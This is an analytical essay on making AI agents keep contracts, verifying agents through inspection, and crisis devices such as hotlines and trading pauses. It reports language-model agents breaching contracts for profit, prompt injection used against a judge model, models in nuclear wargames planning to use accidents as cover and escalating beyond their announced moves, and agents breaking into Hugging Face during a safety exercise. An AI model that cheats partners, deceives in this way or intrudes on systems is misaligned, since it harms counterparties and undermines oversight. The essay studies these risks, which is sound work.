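Breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents either to avoid breaking the contract or that they were in a repeated game and might lose future business. With both sentences, customers' results fell to about the honest program's level and caterers' results fell well below it, so much of the models' apparent skill at making money had come from cheating.

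### When keeping a contract pays

The sentence about future business described no real future, since the agents still carried out only one contract each. If the future were real, Sajja and Zimmermann show how much it would have to matter. Let R be what a party gets if both sides keep the contract, T what it gets by cheating an honest partner, and P what it gets when neither side performs. Suppose that a breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the contract then pays if

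δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ is the weight that the party gives to the next contract relative to this one. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this gives the same threshold of one half as before.

The temptation in ContractSim was smaller. An honest customer averaged about 344, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 366, and a customer who neither pays nor receives anything keeps its budget of 200. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over the honest customer, divided by its gain over the customer who keeps its budget, is roughly 22 / 166, or about 0.13. A customer who expected a one in seven chance of another contract like this one would do better to pay, provided that the caterer could recognise that customer next time.

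Sajja and Zimmermann also argue that it can be rational to keep a contract even if the parties will never meet again. If a caterer could tell in advance that a customer planned to cheat, it would refuse to sign. The customer would therefore do best to plan to pay and stick to that plan when tempted to cheat. This requires that the other party can see the plan, perhaps from the agent's past conduct or by simulating it, and that the agent doesn't reconsider.

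They acknowledge that this argument does not always cover small breaches. Suppose the caterer would earn 50 from the contract but knows that the customer will withhold a last payment of 20. The caterer still expects to earn 30, so it signs anyway, and the customer has no reason to plan to pay in full.

### What a court could seize

A person who breaks a contract has a name, possessions and usually a future in which other people remember the breach, but an AI agent may have none of these. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and end agents at will, so an agent may lack a stable reputation. If a principal deletes an agent that has cheated, the victim gets nothing back, and if the principal copied the agent first, it can return under another name.

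Reputation could also be more informative among AI agents, because all copies of a model share its tendencies. A caterer that knew how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in ContractSim could ask any customer using it to pay in full before the last delivery. But a single sentence in the instructions changed how often these models cheated, and a trading partner normally can't see the instructions. A model's record is therefore a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave. The record of the principal, who chooses both the model and its instructions, may be a better guide.

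One proposal is to make the principal legally liable for whatever its agent agrees to and does. Existing law already does this in part. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice about a refund that its website's chatbot had given a passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself. The case concerned advice, but a company would be just as hard to deal with if it could disown its software's promises.

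Liability can work even if the agent fears nothing, because a principal who has to pay for breaches has a reason to add the sentence that prevents most of them.

But victims have to find the principal and consider it worth suing. If a principal runs 10,000 agents and each withholds a final payment of $30, the principal gains $300,000, while each victim loses less than a lawyer would charge to write a letter. Even if one victim in four sued and won, each would have to receive more than $120 to make the scheme unprofitable, but courts in contract cases generally award only what the victim has lost. A principal can also act through a company with no assets, or from a country where the victim can't enforce a judgment.

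Another objection is that liability would punish principals for mistakes they couldn't have foreseen. Nearly half of the caterers' breaches in ContractSim were accidents. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the principal at least chose to use the agent and can buy insurance. A more serious limit is that liability needs a court with power over both parties, so it offers little to governments whose agents negotiate with each other, the situation Fearon's theory describes.

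A second proposal is to require the kind of deposit described earlier before an agent can trade. In ContractSim, a deposit equal to the last payment would remove the customer's gain from withholding that payment. Deposits suit agents that principals can copy and delete, because the caterer wouldn't need to know who the customer was or whether it would exist next week.

Deposits tie up money. A principal with 10,000 open contracts would need $300,000 to cover a $30 deposit on each, which smaller competitors might not be able to afford. Careful parties can also lose deposits through bad luck. A caterer that takes care but still fails 2.8 per cent of the time, forfeiting $100 each time, loses an average of $2.80 per contract and will presumably charge more to make up for it.

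Someone also has to decide whether a breach has happened. Software can check whether a payment arrived, but it can't easily tell whether the soup was edible. If the customer's word is enough, the customer can demand a discount by threatening to complain, which is a new form of hold-up. A judge model could hear both sides, but the judge in CT-Bench had a much easier job, because it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular square and nobody had told the players to deceive it. Some entrants in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament used prompt injection just to get a better price, so a judge that controlled real money would be an obvious target.

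Each proposal could partly make up for the other's weaknesses. Deposits seem best suited to small, standard contracts whose terms software can check and which nobody would bother to sue over. Liability makes more sense for large contracts whose terms need interpretation, where a deposit would be too expensive and a lawsuit would be worth the trouble. Neither would help much with contracts like those from ContractSim's most uncertain setting, which could leave a party worse off even if both sides kept every promise.

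## Inspection and the disclosure of secrets

Deposits and lawsuits deter cheating only if someone can detect it. To do so, a state may have to send inspectors into an enemy's factories and bases. Inspection can also reveal private information. In the earlier example, A risked a war because it did not know whether B was tough or soft. If A could inspect B's army, it would demand 70 from a tough B and 90 from a soft one, and B would accept either way. But A's inspectors would also learn where to attack B.

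### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars, because the two sides could agree on the likely outcome in advance and save the money. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it.

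In their model, B promises not to arm, and A rewards it with a better settlement for as long as A sees no cheating. If we leave out the discount on future benefits, B keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that fails. S is the most A can offer as a reward, G is what B gains by being armed instead of punished, and k is what the attempt costs. Suppose S is 20, G is 100, k is 4 and λ is 0.2. Before counting the lost reward, B expects to gain 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 16 by cheating. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. Its expected loss is therefore 20 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) = 4 + 16τ. To deter cheating, this loss must be at least 16, so A needs at least a 75 per cent chance of detecting a failed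 attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

If A can learn enough from spies and satellites, B doesn't have to admit inspectors. Otherwise B must admit them, and the deal also has to be safe for B. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100. B could get 35 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, while war is worth 45 to A. These add up to 80, so some split satisfies both. But if the inspectors' findings raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85, war becomes worth 70 to A. The two sides then need 105 between them, so no deal is possible.

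Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by trying a deal.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated the superpowers' land-based missiles of that range. Earlier agreements covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller and moved around on launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and radar to Soviet spies.

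In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but not dangerous. Despite good inspections, the treaty did not last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it among several agreements that the parties later abandoned, and notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of another, New START, a year after invading Ukraine.

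Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms talks between the world wars and in Iraq before 2003. The arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They picked the cases for their variety, and much else changed between the talks that failed and those that succeeded. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

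### Haggling over a secret price

Secrets can also prevent a deal when neither side can attack the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. They prove that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone takes part despite expecting a loss.

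Suppose the values a seller and a buyer place on an object are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium economists have worked out for this game, the seller writes two-thirds of her value plus £25, and the buyer writes two-thirds of his plus £8.33. If the object is worth £40 to her and £60 to him, she asks for £51.67 and he offers £48.33, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have left them £20 better off in total.

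More generally, they trade only if his value is at least £25 above hers. No other procedure does better on average in this case. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so they account for only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

Each side can get a better price by misstating its value. To make honesty the better choice for both, a procedure has to give each of them a large enough share of the gain, and the two shares add up to more than the gain. In this example, an outsider would have to contribute £16.67 per negotiation to cover the shortfall, which equals the average gain from trade.

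The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be £1 or £4 and the buyer's only £0 or £3, a fixed price of £2 means they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The proof assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to people however much money they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

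Better bargaining would not prevent the lost sales, because the theorem already assumes that both sides bargain as well as they can. AI agents might do better if they could prove what their principals would accept. A seller has no way to prove the lowest price she would take, but her agent may have that price written in its instructions. If the agent shows the buyer that its limit is £40, however, the buyer will offer £40, so the seller would want to reveal the limit only to a buyer who was already bound to share the gain.

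### Revealing a secret only to those who are bound

Sometimes the ability to prove things is enough by itself to bring secrets out. If B could prove its strength at no risk, a strong B would do so, and A would conclude that a silent B was weak. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure forces the next until everything is disclosed.

Unravelling can fail when the proof would also reveal another secret. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown and had already used inspection visits for that purpose. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

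DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse a war with the same structure. For illustration, suppose B has a weak point in one of two places. A surprise attack on the right place gains A 10 and harms B by 25, while an attack on the wrong one loses A 20. If A has to guess, it would lose 5 on average, so it leaves B alone. But inspecting B's army would also reveal the weak point. If a tough B lets inspectors in, it gets 30 from the deal and then loses 25 in the attack. It does better to keep them out and fight, so the chance of war stays at one in four.

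Now suppose each side can submit a binding policy that depends on the other's. B's policy is to reveal everything if A's policy rules out the surprise attack and limits A's demand to 65 from a tough B and 88 from a soft one. Under its own policy, A accepts those limits if B reveals everything, and otherwise demands 90. There is no war, and because the policies are binding, neither side has to trust the other's word. A tough B now gets 35 instead of 30, a soft B gets 12 instead of 10, and A averages 82.25 instead of 78.75.

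DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this. With such policies, the parties can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including those that waste nothing, as long as each party gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it and kept their secrets. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit no longer applies, because nobody needs a reward for telling the truth when the other side can check it. Bad outcomes can also be equilibria, as in Tewolde and colleagues' theorem about mediators and contracts.

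The proof assumes a good deal about the parties. Agents built on language models meet some of the assumptions only in special cases.

| Assumption | Agents built on language models |
|---|---|
| Nobody can disclose a false secret | Fails for anything the agent merely states, but can hold for records that outsiders can check |
| A policy controls what the party later does | Fails for a promise or a written instruction, but holds if other software makes the move |
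| Each side's policy can respond to the other's | Possible with short programs, but doubtful if the policy exists only in a neural network |
| A party can show its policy without its secret | Fails if both are in the same set of instructions |
| Both sides start with the same beliefs about possible secrets | An idealisation for people and machines alike |
| Both sides can use the same random draw | Easy to provide |

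DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and powers of commitment that their result requires. They present the result as an ideal to work towards. Zhu and colleagues object that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical, and that different developers may build incompatible commitment devices.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a way for agents to reveal their policies without revealing their secrets. Each agent would place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies could read each other completely, but could report only what the agents' policies allowed them to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would erase its contents. People can't do the same, because a diplomat who has read the other side's files can't be made to forget them. The scheme needs no mediator,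 but both sides have to trust whoever built the environment.

### What an inspector can check about an AI agent

An inspector might want to examine an agent's weights (the numbers set by training), its instructions or its likely behaviour. The weights are the easiest to identify, because they can be checked with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes if the file does. Some processors can also sign a statement of what software they have loaded. If the other side trusts the chip's maker and nobody has tampered with the chip, it can use that statement to confirm that an agent is running the same model, with the same instructions, that an auditor examined earlier. But this doesn't show what the model will do, or whether its principal is running a second agent elsewhere.

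Instructions are much easier to understand than weights, and they can strongly affect behavior. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment, adding a single sentence sharply reduced breaches of contract. A customer's agent could prove to the caterer that its instructions contained such a sentence without showing the rest. But another sentence might cancel it, and only someone who had read all the instructions, including the customer's highest price, could rule that out.

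Behaviour can be tested, but only by sampling. If an agent keeps 100 test contracts out of 100, its true breach rate could still be almost 3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the agent doesn't treat them differently. The wording of a request can also change the result. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but listed several when the user claimed to be the likely victim. An inspector who had tried only the first wording would have misjudged what the model would provide.

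Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might eventually let an inspector look directly for a plan to cheat. Researchers can already find internal patterns that are associated with particular concepts. But an inspector needs evidence that there is no such plan, and finding nothing is weak evidence when nobody can account for everything in the network. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained agents could recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

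Agreements between governments about AI would face Coe and Vaynman's original problem. They expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships. Big data centres are also conspicuous, so governments could perhaps limit their number without any inspectors. A limit on what the data centres compute would be harder to monitor. It would resemble the limits on air forces that governments discussed between the world wars, which failed partly because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft.

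To check the computing itself, inspectors would need access to the machines that hold the weights. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy may be especially severe here, because a spy who copied the weights would have the model itself, not just information about it, as with the layout of a missile base. The closest equivalent to the missile-factory sensor would be a device that reported only whether a computation had broken the agreed limit. This would work only if both governments trusted the device and the inspected side could not move the work to machines without one.

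### An inspector that forgets

Coe and Vaynman also consider having a third party inspect everything and reveal only whether the state is complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but each side may suspect that the inspector favours the other or that spies have infiltrated its staff, as the CIA reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable language model as the trusted third party. The model keeps no memory between uses, and strict rules limit what can go into it and what can come out. Cryptography can already do some of this without a trusted third party. In secure multi-party computation, for example, several parties compute a joint result from their private data without showing each other the data. The proposal is meant for problems where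 such methods are not yet feasible. For instance, two companies might want to know whether their secret research plans overlap enough to justify a joint project. That question is hard to express as an exact calculation, but a model could judge it by reading both plans.

The same idea could help in markets for information. Buyers can't tell whether a report is worth its price without reading it, but once they have read it, they no longer need to pay. A human buyer might sign a confidentiality agreement, but would still remember what the report said. The buyer's AI agent could read the report in a sealed environment, decide whether to buy it, and lose all record of it if it decided not to.

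A model that forgets what each side tells it protects their secrets, but this does not make them honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already covers a coordinator who hears both sides' values in confidence and announces only whether they trade and at what price. If the seller says her limit is £55 when it is really £40, a forgetful model is no better able than that coordinator to detect the lie.

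The intermediary therefore has to check the secret against something. It can check a bank balance, a stock of missiles or a supplier's invoices. The lowest price a seller will accept is harder to check, even if it appears in her agent's instructions, because she can write £55 there and change it later if no buyer appears. An inspector can't see the limit she actually has in mind. So AI intermediaries are likely to help more with disputes about facts than with disputes about how much the parties want something.

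Even short answers can reveal a secret. If the intermediary answers yes or no to questions such as "would the buyer pay at least £50?", the seller can find the buyer's limit between £0 and £100 to the nearest pound in seven questions. The parties have to agree in advance on the questions and the form of the answers. They also need protection against prompt injection in the documents the model reads.

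### When proof makes things worse

The danger of disclosure discussed so far is that an enemy might exploit what it learns. Mattsson and colleagues show that merely being able to prove something can also do harm. Their paper is mostly about whether an AI adviser can help people defend themselves without also helping attackers, but two of its results are about advice that backfires on the defender.

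In the first, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The payoffs depend on what the attacker does.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

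Without further information, the attacker averages 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender gets 2 either way.

The outcome changes if an AI knows the defender's strength, wants to help the defender and can publicly prove what it knows. If the defender is strong, the AI says so and the attacker stays away. If the AI is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. The attacker's average rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so their combined average falls from 3.5 to −1. The same unravelling would have prevented the war between A and B, but here it causes a major attack half the time.

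The second result holds even without a public announcement. A defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so without help it declines and gets a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells it the right answer, acting on that answer becomes its best move. The attacker knows this and changes its plan, which lowers the defender's payoff to 2.

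Both examples work only if the two sides' interests are not completely opposed and the AI can't commit in advance to staying silent. If it could, the defender would be as well off as without it. The examples prove only that such games exist. Their payoffs were chosen for that purpose, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about a party whose evidence, if fully revealed, would let the other side take all the gains from a deal. In some equilibria, that party is worse off than if it had no way to disclose the evidence.

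Partial disclosure sometimes avoids the harm. Another of Mattsson and colleagues' games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender averages 0.5, the same as with no information. If the AI reveals it only in the two situations where knowing it helps the defender, the average rises to 0.75.

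A rule that every AI agent must be open to inspection could create the first of these problems on a large scale. Principals in strong positions would gladly let their agents prove their strength, and rivals would learn to treat any agent that offered no proof as an easy target. Principals who foresaw this might prefer agents that could not prove their strength, if rivals knew that they couldn't.

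## Crisis simulations, hotlines and automatic pauses

Inspections take months to arrange, but in a crisis a government may have only minutes to decide whether the other side is attacking. In Fearon's model, a war starts because the two sides fail to reach a deal, but a war can also start because one side wrongly believes the other has already attacked.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that B is about to attack A. A's warning system sounds an alarm for 90 per cent of real attacks, but also on 1 per cent of days without one. Because quiet days are so common, an alarm means only about an 8 per cent chance of a real attack, and a leader who has to respond at once must decide on that basis. If A has time for a second, independent check with the same error rates, another alarm raises the chance to 89 per cent, while no alarm lowers it to about 1 per cent.

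Precautions make the problem worse. If A puts its bombers on alert after a false alarm, B's own warning system may detect the bombers.

### Hotlines, rules at sea and agreed delays

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving urgent cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages are easier to translate accurately than speech, and they give the reader time to think.

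A hotline delivers messages faster but doesn't necessarily make them more believable. If B tells A that a missile launch was an accident, A knows that an attacker would make the same claim. A hotline helps most when the message contains something the other side can check. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could see whether the aircraft went where he said.

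The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 tried to prevent false alarms between the American and Soviet navies. Their warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required ships to use common signals and both navies to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. The navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, though relations between the two governments were also improving for other reasons.

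Such rules make a warning sign more informative. If they cut A's false alarms from 1 per cent of quiet days to 0.1 per cent, A would have a false alarm about once every three years instead of once every three months. The chance that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 8 per cent to 47 per cent.

Governments have also tried agreeing to wait. Members of the League of Nations promised not to go to war until three months after arbitrators had ruled on their dispute. The delay gives both sides time to check again, but it doesn't help a state that expects to be weaker in three months. It also gives an advantage to whoever breaks the promise first. Italy ignored the rule when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

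### People and models in the same wargame

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared how people and language models handle a crisis. They recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and asked them to advise the American president. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommended a response and decided how freely the navy could use a new AI-controlled weapon. The teams then learned that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and recommended what to do next.

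The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

The game offered 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, GPT-3.5 and the human teams did not differ significantly in how often they chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is limited evidence of agreement, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

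On the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. Teams that had begun with mostly de-escalatory choices often became aggressive after the misfire. This happened in 65 per cent of cases for the experts, 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The true human figure could be from about 50 to 78 per cent, so only the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggest much of a difference from the experts.

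The discussions differed more than the decisions did. The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement by arguing. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, had no statistically significant effect on what the team did. A government that consulted such a model to hear a range of opinions would get the same opinion from each imaginary adviser.

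Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* in 2024, the same year as *Human vs. Machine*. They had language models run simulated countries, and the models got into arms races and tended to escalate. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

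In 20 of the 21 games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

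Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. But the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to represent an accident, and this twice turned a nuclear threat or a limited strike by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

Eight of the options involved a concession, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Threats didn't work well. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent stepped back only 25 per cent of the time.

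Time limits seem to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

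The accidents in the experiment come closest to the problem that hotlines address. They happened in 86 per cent of the games, and only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident. An honest message could have helped, but some models considered exploiting the accidents instead. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing." Gemini planned to benefit from looking more reckless than it was.

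The players' public announcements were also a kind of hotline, but not a very trustworthy one. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At the middle and upper levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, so an opponent who had learned to trust it early in the crisis would have been misled once the stakes rose.

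### Dispositions and stories

These results may show how the models would behave with real power, or only how they continue a story about a nuclear crisis. Payne's instructions gave the leaders personalities, and one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again." Gemini wrote in character that "my reputation is built on challenging the established order." A model trained on many Cold War thrillers might reasonably predict that the leader in such a story won't back down. Every game also ended with a winner, which gave the players little reason to settle.

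Two findings count against this objection, though neither settles it. Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the people they were simulating were only playing a role, and the results did not change significantly. In Payne's games, models behaved very differently in the same story. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to threats of strategic strikes, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. So the script doesn't determine the outcome, but the models may still be acting it out in different ways.

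The distinction may matter less than it seems for an agent in real use, because its instructions also give it a role. An agent told to protect its country's reputation whatever the consequences could escalate whether or not it "really" wanted to. The objection is a bigger problem for the numbers. The 95 per cent rate of nuclear use in these games can't be used to estimate the rate under other instructions, and no people played the same games for comparison.

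A better test would present the same choices in neutral terms, as Tewolde and colleagues did in their games, to see whether the models still refused to make concessions. Researchers could also test models on decisions outside crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation.

### The Flash Crash

Automated systems trading real money have already produced a crisis. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

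Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same fund had taken more than five hours.

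High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell too, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program with this rule sells about 900 in the next. If they pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers.

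By 2:45 p.m. the loop was running very fast. According to the regulators' summary, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. Over roughly the same period, the price fell 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software detected the danger of a further cascade and stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Some sellers held back and new buyers appeared. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

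Researchers still disagree about who was to blame. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way that day as on the three days before. This fits the idea of a feedback failure, in which programs can together produce a disaster while each follows its normal rules.

This case differs from the failed bargain between A and B because no trader was holding out for a better share or threatening to wreck the market unless others gave way. A mediator would have had no dispute to settle, and a contract between the traders would have needed to anticipate the loop. The remedy was to interrupt the loop long enough for people and programs to reassess. A five-second pause would not have helped B in the earlier example, because B attacks today out of concern that A will be stronger next year.

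### Crisis devices at machine speed

The crash also shows how a pause can go wrong. Many firms' stock-trading programs had their own automatic stops, which took effect at different moments after the fall in the E-Mini. Each firm withdrew as a precaution, but with so many out of the market at once, some shares had hardly any buyers. Sellers then traded at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

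The five-second pause worked because it applied simultaneously to everyone trading the E-Mini. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could also pause all its agents, because every deal passes through its software. Two governments with automated forces have no shared exchange. Each would have to stop its own systems and trust the other to stop too, and neither may want to wait if striking first is an advantage.

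After the crash, American regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. CME Group now pauses its stock-index futures for two minutes if they move 3.5 per cent within an hour outside American trading hours, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Because the triggers are set in advance, nobody has to negotiate a pause during a panic.

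A pause only helps if something useful can happen during it. During the 2010 pause, buyers could place orders. An AI agent doesn't calm down while it waits, so it needs either new evidence, such as the result of the second check in the warning example, or a review by a person. A fixed end time could do harm if the agents treat it as a deadline, given how GPT-5.2 behaved when time was running out.

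Machine speed probably interferes least with rules of conduct like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, because programs can follow them without waiting for anyone and developers can build them in before a crisis starts. For example, two countries could forbid their agents to probe each other's hospitals or power grids, which would make any such probe a more reliable sign of an attack. The countries would still need a way to detect violations.

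Handing decisions back to people restores the delay only if the rest of the system waits for them. On 6 May 2010, some firms switched to manual trading when their programs stopped. Their traders couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, so they handled only some of the shares. Similarly, a general who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation can refuse it, but has little time to find out whether it is wrong.

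Governments may also have reasons to leave people out of the decision. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable, because people are less able to call it off. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame showed that people don't always use a delay to step back.

### A hotline for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on almost everything except that the American version uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese version uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due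 in November.

Like the hotline of 1963, the channel is for people. It is meant to prevent a government from mistaking an AI system's accident for a deliberate attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. Something similar had already happened between companies in July, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

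A government can't use the channel to warn another about an accident that the developer hasn't noticed. OpenAI's technical report from August dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other.

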